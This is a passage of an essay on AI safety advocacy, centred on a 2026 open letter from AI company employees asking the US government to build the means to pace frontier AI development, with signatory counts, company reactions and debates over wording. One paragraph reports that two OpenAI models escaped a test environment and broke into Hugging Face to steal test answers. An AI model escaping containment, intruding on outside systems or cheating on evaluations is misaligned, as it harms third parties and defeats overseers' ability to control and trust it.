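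That last question is the hardest to answer from outside, for the same reason that silence before 2022 is hard to interpret. Leahy and Alfour had heard people admit to the tactic but named none of them. A reader offered a public example. Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a senator quoted this back to him in May 2023, he talked about jobs. Pressed to name his worst fear, he said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", which is true but milder than what he had written.

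That autumn, Holden Karnofsky explained in *We're Not Ready* why he was not campaigning for a pause. He thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president was likely to cancel, was patchily enforced, and had no effect on progress in chips and algorithms. But he held these views with little confidence, did not want to be even a small obstacle if support for bigger measures grew, and recognised that others might misread his lack of advocacy. His explanation is much of what Leahy and Alfour were asking for, and it shows that a person can stay out of a campaign for reasons other than fear.

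The people Leahy and Alfour criticised wanted to keep their ties with the AI companies and to seem reasonable to politicians. They were not mainly afraid of upsetting machine learning researchers, either. The habit of silence persisted in late 2023, although much of the original reason for it had gone, because the researchers had heard the request for a pause and most had carried on much as before.

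## The 2026 letter from AI company employees on pacing development

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help give the world the ability to slow AI development. Safety advocates had expected for years that such a request would offend people in these jobs.

### What the employees asked for

Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a few sentences long. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society might then need "the option to buy time". But they wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort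 to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request isn't strictly slowdown advocacy, even under AI Impacts' broad definition, because governments could build every tool the signatories wanted and never use any of them. But the 2026 letter still goes well beyond the 2015 open letter, whose signatories did not suggest that anyone might need to control the speed of AI.

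Many signatories, commenting in a personal capacity, stressed this distinction. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing a "potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need but could not safely invent during a crisis. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

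Others clearly wanted AI to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who works on the first and largest stage of training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want one, or even an indefinite ban. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left public comments, so the comments show that opinions varied but not how many signatories held each one.

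Some news reports missed the distinction. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC7, described the signatories as urging the government to slow AI so that safety measures could catch up. Journalists had misread the Puerto Rico letter in a similar way, although the 2026 letter was closer to how they described it.

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI and disclosed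 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code.

### Who signed

The launch-day list has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from smaller companies. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Willison (2026) noted that by 2 August there were 1,324 signatures, including Ilya Sutskever's. The organisers checked signatories' identities, so they avoided the false names that had embarrassed FLI in 2023.

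In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a call to delay research smacked of obscurantism. In 2026 Shengjia Zhao, who had a similar title at Meta, signed the letter requesting the means to slow AI down and wrote that society might not be ready for the current rate of progress. This doesn't show that either man changed his mind, but it suggests that a leading scientist could now take such a position without obvious embarrassment.

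The signatories were a small minority of the employees at their companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
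| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

These shares are rough. The LinkedIn totals include sales and recruiting staff as well as people who build AI, and the signatories include a recruiter and several sales staff. Some Google signatories work outside DeepMind, including one in Google's cloud business, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower than 1.9 percent. The calculation leaves out Meta.

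At least 4 percent of employees agreed with the request. Some who agreed may not have heard of the letter by that evening, and others may dislike signing things. Counting the other 96 percent as opponents would be as wrong as treating the signatories as speaking for the industry. Zvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 percent of the most prominent employees had signed.

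### How the companies and other researchers responded

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost at once. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point advance so fast that "the world will need to pace" it, and offered to help develop tools for doing so. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Employees of these two companies who signed were therefore taking a position their employers supported.

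According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), Google's official account was silent at first, though Demis Hassabis had proposed two weeks earlier that an American-led international body should be able to slow the whole industry if necessary. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an opposing piece the day the letter came out, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control were more dangerous.

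The executives' disagreement sharpened in September, when Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman had also called for a compact between Washington and Beijing, and said that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, thought AI companies should "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

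Zuckerberg rejected the coordinated slowdown, but he objected more to coordination than to restraint. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said every company has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, at whatever pace that requires. He added that Meta had delayed its own AI agent for months on safety grounds without first demanding that everybody else do the same. He also wanted companies to use most of their computing power to serve people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI, which the July signatories most wanted to be able to slow. Like Andrew Ng in 2023, he answered a call for slower AI by recommending safety in another form.

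Amodei went further in a second essay, proposing a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally by early December.

There is less evidence about researchers who chose not to sign. Huxiu mentions academics and practitioners who suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules through regulation because they were losing ground. Others thought the companies were advertising the power of their products. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, answered such suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, writing that he knew some of the other signatories and believed they were sincere. He suspected that people looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote.

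His testimony is useful but doesn't settle the matter, since a sincere employee can support a rule that also protects the employer's lead. For assessing the fear of alienating researchers, what the critics said matters more than whether it was fair. They distrusted the companies but did not say that the letter had put them off safety research.

O'Callahan also responded to the objection that China would never cooperate. He thought that controlling AI was in the Chinese government's interest too, and that a trustworthy agreement would be very hard to build but worth attempting. Since the leading Chinese companies release their models openly, he argued, outsiders would notice if the releases stopped. He asked people who wanted to win the race instead where the finish line was, and suggested 100 percent unemployment as one possibility.

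### Whether the researchers had changed

The letter is weaker evidence against the alienation fear than it appears, because the signatories were not a random sample of the people whom safety advocates had been afraid to offend. Anthropic employed about a fifth of the staff in Trask's count but supplied half the signatures. Its employees were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI from the start, and many people joined the company for that reason. Its chief executive also signed, which may have encouraged other employees.

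Many of the best-known signatories had been safety advocates for years. Viktoriya Krakovna, who signed as a Google employee, had helped to found FLI, so there was no reason in 2015 to expect a request for caution to alienate her. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, and three of them also signed the letter: Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman.

But the list also includes people whose job is to make AI more capable, such as the head of OpenAI's pretraining systems and others who work on pretraining and reinforcement learning. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but that "right now I kind of wish it was harder". These signatories are better evidence against the fear of alienating researchers than those of the 2015 weapons letter, because a slowdown would restrict their own work.

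A defender of the earlier caution about alienating researchers could claim the letter as a success. Safety advocates spent a decade being friendly to researchers, some of whom rose to senior positions in the companies and asked for a way to slow development once they thought it might be needed. Steven Byrnes had hoped in 2022 that patient teaching would lead to something like this. If advocates had antagonised the field in 2015, some of the signatories might never have taken an interest in safety.

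This is possible, but many signatories gave a simpler reason, that AI had changed. Alex Cloud of Anthropic recalled that a year earlier he had written his own code with some help from Claude, but now he gave Claude high-level instructions and it ran the experiments. Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade, repeatedly revised her forecasts but was still surprised by the speed of progress. Bart Selman had credited technical progress for the field's change in attitude in 2014, and Yoshua Bengio gave the same kind of reason for signing the pause letter. If they and the 2026 signatories understood their own motives, researchers would probably have become more willing to discuss a slowdown even without ten years of tact.

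The letter therefore can't show how researchers would have reacted to the same request in 2015. The November survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, is better evidence of their opinions in 2026 than a petition, which only supporters sign.

### Jobs, access and influence

Employees who don't fear offending colleagues may still fear offending their employer. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation for speaking about the risks of AI. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies.

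Some of this caution seems to have survived. On the launch-day list, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (nearly a quarter) are anonymous, even though the request was mild and many of the 267 worked for companies that endorsed it. They may have feared their managers, future employers or strangers on the internet, or they may have valued their privacy.

Others were open about their concerns. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. At Meta, 62 people signed a letter that their chief executive opposed, though many may have signed before they knew he opposed it, because he published his objections on the same day.

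The most outspoken signatory was Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He signed in July as an Anthropic employee and resigned on 8 September. In the resignation post that Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The July statement contains no criticism of any company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe, so at least some people there could express that view and keep their jobs.

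His resignation also suggests that a company's safety commitments may not keep its staff content. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. Employees who joined because of a pledge like that had reason to look for a rule their employer could not remove.

None of these employees had asked their own company to stop alone. One of Zvi's readers observed that employees' letters work when they pressure management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. The July signatories instead directed their request at Washington, and the reader doubted it would have much effect there. Politicians had largely ignored physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed and said that public signals from credible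 people give officials cover to act.

The signatories had good reasons to appeal to the US government. A company that slows down alone loses its lead, and several signatories mentioned that antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a slowdown. But the appeal also spared them a confrontation with their employers. Employees whose employer helped write the letter learned little about the dangers of dissent by signing it.

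It also let the companies and the government each wait for the other to act. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws also called on the leading companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

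### How much to ask for

Advocates still disagreed about how much they could say without losing support. Zvi thought the letter was well drafted and said about as much as it could for the support it got, since a stronger text would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. He approved of the word "pace", which had fewer negative associations than "pause" or "shutdown". He also approved of leaving the worst dangers vague, so that people could sign whether or not they expected extinction.

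Nate Soares of MIRI, who had told ITIF in 2015 that he was not asking anyone to stop AI work, was much less satisfied. He wanted the signatories to say that society might need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He also objected that the letter opened by saying AI could make the future dramatically better but that this was "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was small or very large, officials would close it, and nobody would begin a statement with the prospect of better commutes. He still called the letter progress and was thankful for the work behind it.

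Zvi agreed with most of this and preferred Soares's sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have greatly reduced the number of signatures. He was probably right. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed but wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and, addressing followers who wanted faster AI, promised to fight a permanent pause. This worry is much milder than the one Byrnes described in 2022. Someone who declines to sign a blunter letter has not turned against safety research, and petition organisers can find out how many signers a word would put off by asking people before they publish.

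Softer wording may also lead the public to underestimate how concerned AI company employees are, if every statement contains only what a thousand of them will sign. Connor Leahy makes much the same complaint about tactical silence. The personal comments partly solved this problem, since Gao and Carroll could support the common request and then say that they wanted more. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI had been unpopular with machine learning researchers in the 2022 pilot study, did something similar. By then an Anthropic employee, he signed the letter and referred readers to a long essay he had published in March on restraining AI development for the sake of safety.

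PauseAI, a grassroots group that campaigns for an international pause, has a different strategy. People raising money for it argue that AI safety already has convincing arguments and detailed policy proposals, yet governments have not imposed a pause or strong controls. They think the AI safety movement has badly neglected the public, and that an organised civic movement would make those proposals more likely to succeed. This strategy applies Katja Grace's point about who "we" are, since people outside the field can ask for a pause even if people inside it would suffer for asking.

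An employee could sign the July letter and still agree with Altman or Amodei. Openly backing PauseAI would mean asking for more than either man's company had endorsed, so it would be a better test of whether staff feel free to disagree with their employers. But employees may be cautious about PauseAI for reasons other than fear. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, where Schulman also works, signed the letter but thought that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Someone with that objection could decline to join a pause campaign even if joining carried no risk.
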